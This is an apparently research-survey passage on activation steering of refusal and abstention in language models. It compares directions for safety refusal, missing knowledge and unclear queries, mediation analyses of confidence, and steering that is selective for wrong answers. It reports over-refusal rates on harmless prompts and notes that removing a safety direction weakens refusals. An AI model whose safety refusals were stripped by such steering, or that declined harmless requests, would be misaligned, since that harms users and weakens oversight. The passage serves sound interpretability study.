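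### Similar rates, different styles

The team then steered three models with the 11 directions. The test set had 100 prompts the model should decline and 100 harmless ones. By design, the models made the wrong choice on half of each group without steering. At the strongest setting, every direction made Gemma decline at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of the harmless ones.

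When a model declines almost everything, though, differences between directions disappear. Weaker settings show that the directions do not all have the same effect at the same strength:

| Direction in Gemma | Strength | Declined when it should | Declined harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Assistance with crimes | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
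| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Incomplete requests | 60 | 94% | 47% |

At strength 60, the direction for treating the model as a person had nearly the same effect as the crime direction at 30. The similarity between them is 0.41, so moving the activations 60 units along the person direction also moves them about 25 units along the crime direction. This result would be expected if both directions acted through a shared component and the person direction contained less of it. It supports the team's description of refusal steering as a single control, provided that different directions adjust it by different amounts.

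At least one direction was a clear exception. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the direction for incomplete requests had no visible effect on either rate, at a strength where the other ten directions made the model decline at least 90% of each group.

The directions also changed the reasons the models gave. The team steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had a language model classify the replies. In Gemma, the direction for treating the model as a person produced replies about the model's own limits every time. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of replies treated the request as unclear, and one began "I can't understand what you're saying". Safety and policy directions mostly produced replies about harm, law or ethics.

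The pattern was weaker in other models. When Llama and Qwen were steered with the direction for treating the model as a person, their most common replies cited safety instead. The wording a direction typically produces in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the wording in another.

These styles also affect the counts, because WildGuard, the classifier that counted refusals, tends to include abstentions such as replies that the request is unclear. The similar "refusal rates" therefore show that many directions can stop a model from answering, not that they all produce safety refusals. When the team removed the safety direction, the models still declined some non-safety requests, which suggests that those refusals also depend on other components.

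### Shared and specific features

The team looked for the shared component using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split an activation into many features. Each feature has its own direction and is active on only a few inputs. For every category, the team ranked the features by how much more often each was active on declined prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered.

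A steering vector made by averaging the directions of the ten highest-ranked features also raised both refusal and over-refusal in Gemma. Randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. In layer 20, any two categories shared at least 767 of their top 1,000 features. The team concludes that a core of shared features makes the model decline in general, while less widely shared features determine the style and subject of the response.

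The steering result supports this more strongly than the overlap does. Ten features are enough to steer, so a list of 1,000 is long, and features far down the list may barely distinguish the two groups of prompts. A shared feature can also respond to different things in different categories. The team asked GPT-4 to label one feature from the prompts that activated it most. The label was "Malware and doxxing requests" for the crime data, but for requests beyond the model's abilities it was about translating or transcribing attached media. The feature could represent a broader property that both kinds of request have, or it could respond to several unrelated things.

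### Effects of one direction on another cause

Itai and colleagues found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. Using the most effective layer for each direction, they measured these similarities:

| Pair of directions | Layers | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and safety | 19 and 17 | 0.19 |
| Unclear query and missing knowledge | 20 and 19 | 0.16 |
| Unclear query and safety | 20 and 17 | 0.09 |

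Even the smallest of these values is well above the 0.02 or so that is typical of random directions, which suggests some relationship.

Even a small overlap between the two directions can affect abstention. Pushing the activations 16 units along the safety direction also moves them about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction, if we ignore that the two directions come from different layers. Directions from matched templates noticeably changed abstention at strengths that low.

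In one example unrelated to safety, the team asked the model who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. Without steering, the model replied that it did not recall her. After the team subtracted the safety direction, the model named Emily Lacey, an actress who is also invented.

Other pairs had similar effects. Subtracting the direction for unclear queries led the model to name an author for the national anthem of Pineworth, a country that does not exist. Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction led it to invent an editor for the *Canberra Times*. The team had classed the newspaper question as unclear because it gives no date, but the unsteered model abstained because it lacked current information, which is a lack of knowledge. Subtracting the direction for one cause may therefore affect some questions classed under another because those questions involve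 both causes.

The effects were asymmetric. Steering along the direction for unclear queries changed abstention on missing-knowledge questions but left safety refusals almost unchanged. Steering along the missing-knowledge or safety direction affected abstention for both of the other causes. Cosine similarity alone cannot explain this asymmetry because it is symmetric. How close the model already is to changing its response also matters. If it is close to answering a question, a small push is enough to make it guess, while the same push may have no visible effect on a firm refusal.

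Itai and colleagues warn that steering meant to reduce needless abstention may also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Anyone who adjusts one kind of caution should therefore measure both.

### Why the similarities differ

| Comparison | Similarity | Layer | Choice of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, missing knowledge and safety | 0.70 to 0.79 | The layer with the highest similarity | One template for both kinds |
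| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, safety and other reasons | −0.06 to 0.72 | Layer 20 for both | Separate sets, mostly with one shared baseline |
| Itai and colleagues, missing knowledge and safety | 0.19 | The most effective layer for each | Templates matched only within each kind |

Son and colleagues chose the layer that maximised similarity, while Itai and colleagues chose each direction's layer for its effect on behaviour. Comparing directions from two layers can lower the similarity, because the model may represent the same property slightly differently in each. But layers 17 and 19 are close together, and each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so the difference in layers is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

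The two teams also matched their prompts differently. Son and colleagues matched a question about a fictional character's phone number with one about a neighbour's, so any difference between such people and public institutions enters both directions. Itai and colleagues built their missing-knowledge pairs from trivia questions and their safety pairs from instructions such as "Write a tutorial". The two sets have little in common except that the model should decline one prompt in each pair. Matching prompts across the two reasons for declining removes irrelevant differences between the directions, but it can also give them irrelevant similarities.

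The models' responses to the prompts may matter more. Son and colleagues kept only questions that the models declined or answered as intended, so both of their directions compare declining with answering. Itai and colleagues grouped prompts by what the model should do. Qwen3-4B did not always abstain on the missing-knowledge prompts, so some of the cautious examples were questions that it would have tried to answer. That weakens any signal for declining in the missing-knowledge direction but not in the safety direction, which would make the two directions less similar.

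Sampling error probably plays a small part. If two estimates each have a similarity of 0.9 to their true directions, and their errors are independent, the measured similarity is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times the true one. A measured value of 0.19 would then correspond to a true value of 0.23, still far below 0.70.

Differences between models could also contribute. Qwen3-4B is smaller than the main models in the other two studies, and in its main setting it reasons step by step before it answers. Itai and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before this reasoning starts, so the model may not yet have computed whether to decline. The Qwen family is a less likely cause, since Son and colleagues found high similarities in both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B.

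Running both sets of prompts through one model and reporting the similarity at every layer would distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the comparison with only the prompts on which the model behaved as intended would show how much that filter affects the result.

### One direction or several

The dispute is partly about what "one direction" means, because one direction can be enough to make a model decline without being the only one that works. Suppose a model declines once its activations have moved 8 units along some direction. Pushing along that direction takes a strength of 8. Pushing along a direction with a similarity of 0.5 to the first takes 16, and one with a similarity of 0.19 takes about 42. All three pushes make the model decline, provided that the larger ones don't make the text incoherent first.

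Two directions can therefore have low similarity and still produce similar effects. In this simple picture, the safety and missing-knowledge directions share a component that stops the model from answering, but each also has parts of its own. The smaller the shared component, the stronger the push needed to stop the model from answering, and the more side effects the push has.

Several studies suggest that even safety refusal has more than one component. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes related work in which Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found multiple independent directions that can control refusal, forming what they call concept cones. Zhang and Sun (2026) separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) drew a similar distinction between harmfulness and refusal.

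This work suggests that if safety refusals and "I don't know" answers share anything, it is more likely to be the later step of not answering than the reason for declining. Harm and missing knowledge are different reasons, so there is little cause to expect their directions to match. A direction computed from prompts mixes the reason with the step of not answering, in proportions that depend on the examples. Two studies can therefore find very different degrees of similarity between the two directions, even in models that work in much the same way.

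Abstention may not need its own signal. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whose work Itai and colleagues summarise, found that one model declined by default and that features for familiar names or things switched this default off. When those features activated by mistake, the model made up an answer. On this account, a model can say "I don't know" because it lacks a signal that it knows the subject, whereas a safety refusal responds to something in the request. Both could still lead to the same default response, which would give them a shared direction.

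Itai and colleagues also cite a 2026 workshop paper by Aaliyan, *Two Refusals or One?*, which applies steering to both safety refusal and missing knowledge.

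## Does steering change the model's confidence or only its opening words?

Adding a steering vector can make a model abstain more often, but the abstention rate alone does not show why. The vector might lower the model's internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, so that it abstains as it would on a harder question. Or it might only make an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff" more likely, and the model then continues from those words.

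| Test | If steering lowers confidence | If steering changes only the opening words |
|---|---|---|
| Force the same opening without steering | Fewer abstentions than with steering | About as many abstentions |
| Read past the opening | The model usually withholds the answer | The model often answers anyway |
| Measure confidence with no option to abstain | It falls | It stays the same |

Both explanations could be partly true. A third possibility is that confidence stays the same, but the model requires more of it before answering.

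### A confidence vector in Gemma 3 27B

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence explanation on multiple-choice questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Each was a hard factual question from the SimpleQA dataset, with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all did.

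For each question, they computed a margin, which is the model's probability for its best answer minus its probability for the abstain option. They compared 25 high-margin questions with 25 low-margin ones. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so neither group contained an abstention. They also balanced the groups by which option the model chose, so that the vector would not simply favour the digit 2 or 3.

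| Group | Best answer | Abstain option | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High margin | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Low margin | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The vector is the average activation of the high-margin group minus that of the low-margin group, at the last token of the prompt. Both groups include only correct answers, so the vector cannot simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. But the groups differ in more than confidence, because the model was close to abstaining in the low-margin group. Of the 0.50 difference in margin, 0.35 comes from the best answer and 0.15 from the abstain option, so the vector probably includes some direct preference for or against choosing "5".

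The team scaled the vector to 3% of the activations' usual length, then added or subtracted up to twice that amount while the model answered 500 other questions. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of them. At the strongest settings, averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% when steered toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. The vector is unlikely to have worked just by disrupting the model, since reversing its direction reversed the effect and even the largest change was only 6% of the activations' usual length.

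### The mediation analysis

To find out how the vector worked, Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate variables. They measured two:

- **Confidence:** the change in the margin between the best answer and the abstain option.
- **Policy:** the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

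For each variable, they estimated how much steering changed it and how much that change affected the log-odds of abstaining, then multiplied the two estimates.

| Route | Effect on log-odds of abstaining | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total | −0.82 | |

The parts add up to more than the total because log-odds are not additive in this kind of model. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering worked mainly by shifting confidence from the abstain option to the answers.

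This measure of confidence, the margin, includes the probability of the abstain option. The model always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative, meaning that abstaining was more probable than any answer. The margin is therefore almost the same thing as the outcome. Steering could change the choice only by changing the margin, whatever it did inside the model.

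Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37, the abstain option had 0.25, and the other three answers shared the remaining 0.38. Suppose steering did nothing except double the weight of the digit "5" before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Other three answers | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Abstain option | 0.25 | 0.40 |
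| Margin | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Best answer's share of the four answers | 49% | 49% |

The model now abstains, and the analysis would record a large fall in confidence, even though the best answer is exactly as likely relative to the other answers as before. Changes in the best answer's probability and in the abstain option's probability had a correlation of −0.89, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because probabilities that must add up to 1 tend to move in opposite directions.

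Another experiment in the same paper supports this objection. The team told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold from 0 to 100%. Confidence measured with the abstain option present already reflected the threshold, which had little further effect on abstention. They concluded that confidence measured this way is partly a result of the decision. The mediation analysis of steering uses the same kind of measurement, so a change in abstention policy alone could appear as a change in confidence.

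Controlling for question difficulty raised the share passing through confidence to 71.0%, but it does not solve this problem. A better test would be to steer the model on questions with no abstain option and see whether its preference for its best answer weakened. Dividing each answer's probability by the total for the four answers would also help. Kumaran and colleagues do this elsewhere in the paper to compare the model's answers with and without the abstain option.

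Their evidence that confidence matters for ordinary abstention is better, because they measured confidence before giving the models the option to abstain. In Gemma, 0.1 higher confidence in that first round was associated with about 43% lower odds of abstaining in the second. In GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. Stated confidence ratings also helped predict abstention in all four models they analysed. These results make it likely that models use something like confidence when they decide whether to answer, but they are correlational and do not establish that the steering vector acts on the same thing.

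The experiment also cannot test whether steering changes only the opening words of a reply, because the model replies with just a single digit.

### Right and wrong answers in the same experiment

Steering toward high confidence raised coverage from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy among answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a small trade-off. Converting the percentages to counts per 100 questions makes the cost easier to see:

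| Strongest steering | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward low confidence | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 |
| Toward high confidence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 |
| Difference | +30.1 | +29.4 | −59.5 |

Steering toward high confidence produced about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones. About 51% of the additional answers were right, twice the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had useful knowledge about many of the questions on which it had abstained. But wrong answers more than tripled, a larger change than the 5.5-point fall in accuracy suggests.

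An even split between right and wrong answers is weak evidence that steering does not act on confidence. Lowering a model's confidence would make it withhold mostly wrong answers only if its confidence tracked correctness well, and this model's did not. A probe trained on the activations at the last token before the answer scored only 0.59 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing. A vector that changed only confidence would therefore still have affected many right answers along with the wrong ones.

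### Forced openings in Qwen3-1.7B

Free-text replies allow a more direct test of the opening words. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei used a probe direction that lay at least 63 degrees from the mean difference. Kazei added it once, at the last token of the prompt, and did not steer the rest of the reply. The test had 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly, 30 on which it had abstained, and 30 that it had answered correctly. The sizes of the additions below are relative to the usual length of the activations.

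| Original reply | Result | None | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like an abstention | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answer | Abstains | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Right answer | Opens like an abstention | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Right answer | Still answers correctly | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

At the higher strengths, nearly every reply to the first group opened like an abstention, but only about a third withheld the answer. For example, when asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the unsteered model wrongly named Luis Llosa. With steering, it began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong. At similar strengths, three random directions and a probe direction trained on shuffled labels produced abstention-like openings on at most 40% of the questions in this group and abstentions on at most 13%.

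Kazei then forced the model to begin its reply with "As", without changing its activations. The model abstained on 11 of the 30 questions, compared with 9 under steering. When forced to begin with "No", it abstained on 8. These rates are statistically indistinguishable, but Kazei notes that the sample is too small to show that they are equal.

This result is only weak support for the explanation based on opening words, because the experiment could hardly have come out differently. Kazei added the direction after the last of the model's 28 layers, where the only remaining step is to turn the activations into probabilities for the next token. The addition came too late to change the activations entering each layer, which are what attention uses from earlier tokens when the model writes later ones. It could therefore affect the rest of the reply only by changing the first token. Forcing that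 token directly should give much the same result.

Two other directions had similar effects. One was the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature for the opening "as", and the other came from numerical optimisation. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but each made the model abstain on about 30% of the questions it had answered wrongly. This is unsurprising, because any direction that makes the model choose the same first word at this point leads to the same reply.

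The experiment is more informative about what happens after the opening. Qwen often went on to answer after an abstention-like phrase, so counting openings would give an abstention rate of nearly 100% instead of 30%. The phrase also reduced accuracy. At the highest strength, about a third of the originally correct answers became wrong, while at most 14% became abstentions.

Subtracting the direction had a clearer effect on whole replies. On questions where Qwen had abstained, subtracting 1.2 times the activations' usual length turned 77% of the replies into wrong answers and left 17% as abstentions. At least 93% of the originally correct answers stayed correct under the same subtraction. In most cases, therefore, stopping the model from opening with an abstention made it guess rather than reveal hidden knowledge.

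The results from Gemma 2 2B are harder to explain by the first word alone, because Kazei added the direction at layer 19, with more layers after it. An addition about six times the activations' usual length made every reply to the wrongly answered questions open like an abstention, and 87% of the replies withheld the answer, but an addition that large is far outside the range of ordinary activations. With an addition of 0.31 times the usual length, the rate was 30%, compared with 3% to 7% for random directions. Forcing openings in Gemma and comparing the results with steering at layer 19 would be a fairer test than the one in Qwen. In Llama 3.2 3B, only 12 questions were available for turning wrong answers into abstentions, and large additions in either direction increased abstention, so that result is weak evidence about the direction itself.

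### Recognising a name

Steering could also affect whether the model recognises the person or thing in the question, which is an earlier cause of abstention. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond to known or unknown names. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) describe this procedure and then re-test the result.

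The original team asked Gemma 2 2B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They chose the features that best separated known from unknown names across all four subjects. Adding the direction of an unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer nearly all questions about unknown names. Adding a known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who does not exist.

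These results fit the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model declines to answer by default unless features for familiar names switch that default off. Recognising a name is different from being confident in an answer, since a model may have seen a composer's name many times without learning where the composer was born. If steering acts on recognition, it can change whether the model answers without changing its confidence in any particular answer or directly promoting an opening phrase.

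Models may differ in whether they answer or abstain by default. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and abstains only when something in the question, usually a recent date, triggers it. One of its sparse autoencoder features was active on every abstention and corresponded to the usual opening, but Kazei found no comparable feature for made-up answers among 32,768 candidates. Such a feature could still exist, because the search covered one autoencoder at one layer, and that autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like a model that abstains by default. On questions about events after its training cutoff, it abstained on 97.5% of those it didn't answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training sets the default, and notes that Llama 3's post-training included a stage that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise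 get wrong.

### The re-test and its scoring rules

In October 2026, Che and Li repeated the steering experiment with the unknown-name feature on 400 questions about unknown names, 100 for each subject. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and added the feature's direction to the activations from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. The added vector was roughly twice as long as the activations. Abstentions rose from 132 to 316: 197 replies changed to abstentions and 13 changed the other way.

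The size of the effect depended on how they counted. Ferrando and colleagues had identified abstentions by searching for set phrases. Che and Li instead had a language model sort each reply into one of six categories, with the instruction that any substantive answer counts as an answer, even if the reply also expresses doubt. They applied both rules to the same replies:

| Scoring rule | Without steering | With steering | Increase |
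|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model labels | 132 (33.0%) | 316 (79.0%) | 46.0 points |
| Set phrases | 130 (32.5%) | 369 (92.3%) | 59.8 points |

The two totals were almost equal without steering but differed by 53 replies with it. A rule can therefore look accurate on ordinary replies and still exaggerate the effect of steering. One likely reason is that steering produces replies that contain an abstention phrase but still answer the question, as in Kazei's experiment. Che and Li do not say how many of the 53 replies did this. The language-model labels also contain errors, but their balanced accuracy for abstention was 94% on 574 replies labelled by two people.

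The categories also provide some evidence about the opening words:

| Reason for not answering | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is unknown or uncertain | 52 (39%) | 116 (37%) |
| The name or premise is invalid | 43 (33%) | 105 (33%) |
| The model lacks some ability or access | 29 (22%) | 79 (25%) |
| Plain refusal to answer | 8 (6%) | 16 (5%) |

Every category of abstention at least doubled, but each category's share of the total barely changed. The vector seems to have made all the model's usual kinds of abstention more common. If it had only promoted one stock phrase, one category would probably have grown much more than the others. This even growth could happen because the vector acts before the model chooses its wording, but a single opening such as "I" or "Unfortunately" could also lead to several of these categories.

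### Does the model itself use the feature?

A feature can make a model abstain under strong steering even if it has little effect on the model's normal decisions. Che and Li therefore tested the unknown-name feature at values it takes on ordinary questions. Without steering, its median value was about 5 and its maximum about 32, while the published steering raised it to about 118.

On 400 new questions, they set the feature only at the last token of the name. With a value of 15.5, near the top of the normal range, abstention rose from 37.0% to 38.5%, but this could be due to chance. A value of about 118 raised it to 49.0%. This 12-point rise is much smaller than the 46-point rise in the first experiment, even though the feature reached about the same value at that token in both experiments. Most of the original effect therefore seems to depend on adding the direction at the later tokens,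 closer to where the reply begins.

Next, they paired questions about known and unknown names and swapped the feature's values between them. Copying the value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question tests whether the feature is enough to cause the extra abstentions. Copying in the other direction tests whether those abstentions depend on it. They did the same with mean-difference directions computed from known and unknown names, also at the last token of the name. The percentages are shares of the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question, which was 27.7 points over 148 pairs in Gemma and 44.8 points over 400 pairs in Llama.

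| Swapped value | Model | Extra abstention when copied into known-name questions | Abstention removed when copied into unknown-name questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Mean-difference direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Mean-difference direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

For the single features, all four effects were small enough to be due to chance. The 12%, for example, corresponds to a net change of 5 replies in 148. A separate test of the known-name feature used pairs of common and rare names for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". Using the common name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none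 of it.

The method can detect effects at ordinary values. Che and Li set a refusal direction in Gemma to its average value on prompts that told the model to refuse, and refusals on other prompts rose by 29 points. The weak results are therefore evidence against the two published features being the main switch for abstention, but not against the wider idea that recognising a name affects whether the model abstains. Information about whether a name is recognised could be spread across many features or carried by a denser direction.

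The mean-difference direction in Llama is better evidence that steering changes more than the opening words. Copying its ordinary values at the last token of the name, well before the reply, produced 89% of the natural difference in abstention. An effect that starts that early is hard to explain as a push toward particular opening words, but it could reflect familiarity with the name rather than confidence in an answer.

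Yet copying known-name values into unknown-name questions removed only 7% of the difference in Llama. The model may represent familiarity in several places, so changing one leaves the others intact, or later layers may compensate for the change. The pattern was reversed in Gemma, which suggests that the direction contributes to abstention but usually needs other signals too. A mean-difference direction can therefore be enough to make one model abstain but not another, even when researchers compute it from the same kinds of names at the same layer.

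## Does steering toward abstention withhold wrong answers more than right ones?

A steering vector that raises a model's abstention rate may only be making it answer less often, whatever the question. Suppose that a model gives 30 right and 50 wrong answers to 100 questions and abstains on the other 20. Two different vectors could each raise its abstentions to 60:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among answered |
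|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30 | 50 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Unselective vector | 15 | 25 | 60 | 37.5% |
| Selective vector | 25 | 15 | 60 | 62.5% |

Accuracy among answered questions rises only if steering withholds a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The selective vector withholds 70% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones. Effective reliability, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is easier to improve. It rises from −0.20 to −0.10 even with the unselective vector, because a model that is wrong more often than right scores higher if it abstains at random.

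Some experiments on abstention can't show whether steering withholds wrong answers more than right ones. Che and Li raised abstention by 42 percentage points on questions about songs and 52 on questions about films, but they asked only about names the model did not know, so it had few right answers to withhold.

A useful vector should also be more effective than a random direction, because the model may be so close to abstaining on some questions that any disturbance would make it abstain.

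### Four classes of questions

Sadeghi and Becker tested selectivity by sorting questions before they steered. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". Each model gave one main answer, always choosing the most probable next token, and five more answers with some randomness. The six answers determined the class:

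| Class | Main answer | Other answers | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0, correct | Right | Any | 845 | 472 | 644 |
| C1, knowledge-available error | Wrong | At least one is right | 71 | 33 | 35 |
| C2, uncertain error | Wrong | None is right, and at most two repeat the main answer | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| C3, confident error | Wrong | None is right, and at least four repeat the main answer | 259 | 83 | 576 |

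Errors repeated exactly three times are in a separate class. The models already abstained on 57% to 78% of the 4,000 questions without steering, so the table covers a minority of them.

The classes are approximate. If a model gives the right answer to a question 15% of the time, there is a 44% chance (0.85⁵) that none of the five extra answers is right. Some C2 questions therefore belong in C1. "I don't know" also doesn't count as a repeat, so a model could have answered a C2 question once and abstained the other five times.

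Sadeghi and Becker's steering direction toward "unknown" was the average activation for questions where none of the six answers was right, minus the average for questions where at least one was. Abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the first group, so the direction mainly contrasts questions on which the model abstains with questions it answers correctly. They computed the direction from one half of the questions and used it to steer the other half. The random direction had the same side effect on neutral sentences.

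### Uncertain and confident errors

Steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but few confident ones. The table gives the rise in abstention in percentage points:

| Questions | Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors (C2) | Toward "unknown" | 44.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 |
| Uncertain errors (C2) | Random | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors (C3) | Toward "unknown" | 5 | 4 | 2 |
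| Correct answers (C0) | Toward "unknown" | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

In absolute numbers, steering withheld about 93 of these wrong answers and 63 right ones in Llama, 40 wrong and 14 right in Qwen, and 72 wrong and 5 right in Gemma. In every model it withheld a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so steering toward "unknown" was selective overall.

Steering withholds wrong answers more than right ones almost entirely because it withholds uncertain errors. In Llama, it withheld a smaller share of the confident errors than of the correct answers. This suggests that steering mostly separates confident answers from uncertain ones, and that it helps because uncertain answers are more often wrong. Sadeghi and Becker did not split the correct answers by how often the model repeated them, so we can't tell whether the withheld correct answers were also uncertain.

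Steering along a random direction also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, so part of this pattern doesn't depend on which direction is used. Steering toward "unknown" raised abstention on uncertain errors about six times as much as the random direction did in Llama, three times as much in Qwen, and far more in Gemma.

To see why the same push affects uncertain and confident errors so differently, suppose it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of abstaining, which start at −1 for an uncertain answer and −5 for a confident one.

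| Answer | Chance of abstaining without steering | After adding 2 | After adding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 27% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Confident | 0.7% | 4.7% | 95% |

Moderate steering can withhold wrong answers more than right ones, even though it is applied equally to every question. Steering strong enough to withhold confident wrong answers makes the model abstain on nearly every question, including those it would have answered confidently and correctly.

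### Errors on facts the model has

Abstaining is the best a model can do when it lacks a fact. If it has the fact and still answers wrongly, a correction would be better, but steering toward "unknown" rarely produced one. It corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, while the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. With only 33 to 71 such questions per model, these differences could be chance. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that steering switched the models between nearly tied answers and did not retrieve the fact.

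Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied errors on known facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first asked each factual question directly. If a model consistently failed, they classed its error as missing knowledge. If it consistently succeeded, they put the question in other prompts with the same meaning and looked for wrong answers. They then divided both kinds of error by how certain the model was:

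| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

"Informed hedging" here means a wrong answer given with low certainty, whether or not the wording is cautious.

Simhi and colleagues tested their classification of errors by steering the model toward correct answers, which they argue can work only if the model knows the fact. Steering reduced errors on known facts by up to 22% and errors from missing knowledge by less than 8%. This difference supports their classification but doesn't prove that each label is right. Sadeghi and Becker's test with a random direction shows that steering in any direction can correct a few answers.

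Certainty misalignment, where a model is confidently wrong about a fact it knows, is the hardest category for selective abstention. These errors occurred at rates from 9% to 43%. They were more consistent across prompts than other errors, so repeating the same prompt may not reveal the right answer. Methods that reduced errors well on average did disproportionately badly on them. A probe trained to detect them did better than general methods, but only by 1% to 5%.

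### Directions for unanswerable questions

A model can also lack an answer because the text it was given doesn't contain one. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B a passage and a question, with an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. They found a direction as follows:

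1. They computed a mean-difference direction, unanswerable minus answerable, at every layer and at each of the chat-template tokens after the prompt.
2. They added each of these candidates to the activations for separate validation questions and measured the log-odds that the reply would begin with "un", the first token of "unanswerable".
3. They kept the candidate that raised these log-odds the most. It always came from near the middle of the model.

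They classified a new question as unanswerable if the dot product between its activations and the direction, scaled to length 1, exceeded a threshold chosen on validation data.

The four test datasets each had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. When the direction came from the same dataset as the test, it detected 83.6% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 81.9% in Gemma. A trained classifier detected 87.0% and 86.4%. On new datasets, the classifier's detection rate fell by about 30 percentage points on average, while the direction's fell by about 7.

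A high detection rate can be as misleading as a high abstention rate. In Llama, the direction from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia passages, detected 97.9% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions combine several facts. But the macro-average F1 score, which also counts mistakes on answerable questions, was only 48.6%. Together, these figures imply that the method also flagged about 84% of the answerable questions. The direction did separate the two groups, but the threshold from SQuAD was wrong for MuSiQue. With a threshold reset using MuSiQue validation questions, the method detected 76.7% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged about 23% of the answerable ones.

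With new thresholds, the directions also worked on questions without a passage. F1 scores were 71% to 79% on SelfAware, which includes questions that are unanswerable because they are subjective or have no scientific consensus, but only 59% to 62% on CREPE, whose questions contain false premises. A direction for missing information in a passage therefore seems to transfer better to some reasons for abstaining than to others.

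Adding the directions was much less selective than using them as detectors. Without steering, the models abstained on about 64% of the unanswerable test questions. At a strength of 2, they abstained on nearly every validation question, with rates for unanswerable and answerable questions only 1.6 points apart. The method for choosing a direction may have contributed to this, because it gave higher scores to candidates that made "un" more likely on answerable questions too. But a high enough steering strength would probably remove the difference even with a well-chosen direction.

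### The best probe and the best steering direction

For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did when both had equal side effects. They explain most of this gap with the rule that only the part of the push along the mean difference changes behaviour. For example, if a probe direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the mean difference and can be pushed 1.4 times as hard for the same side effect, its expected effect is 0.3 × 1.4, or 42% of the mean difference's.

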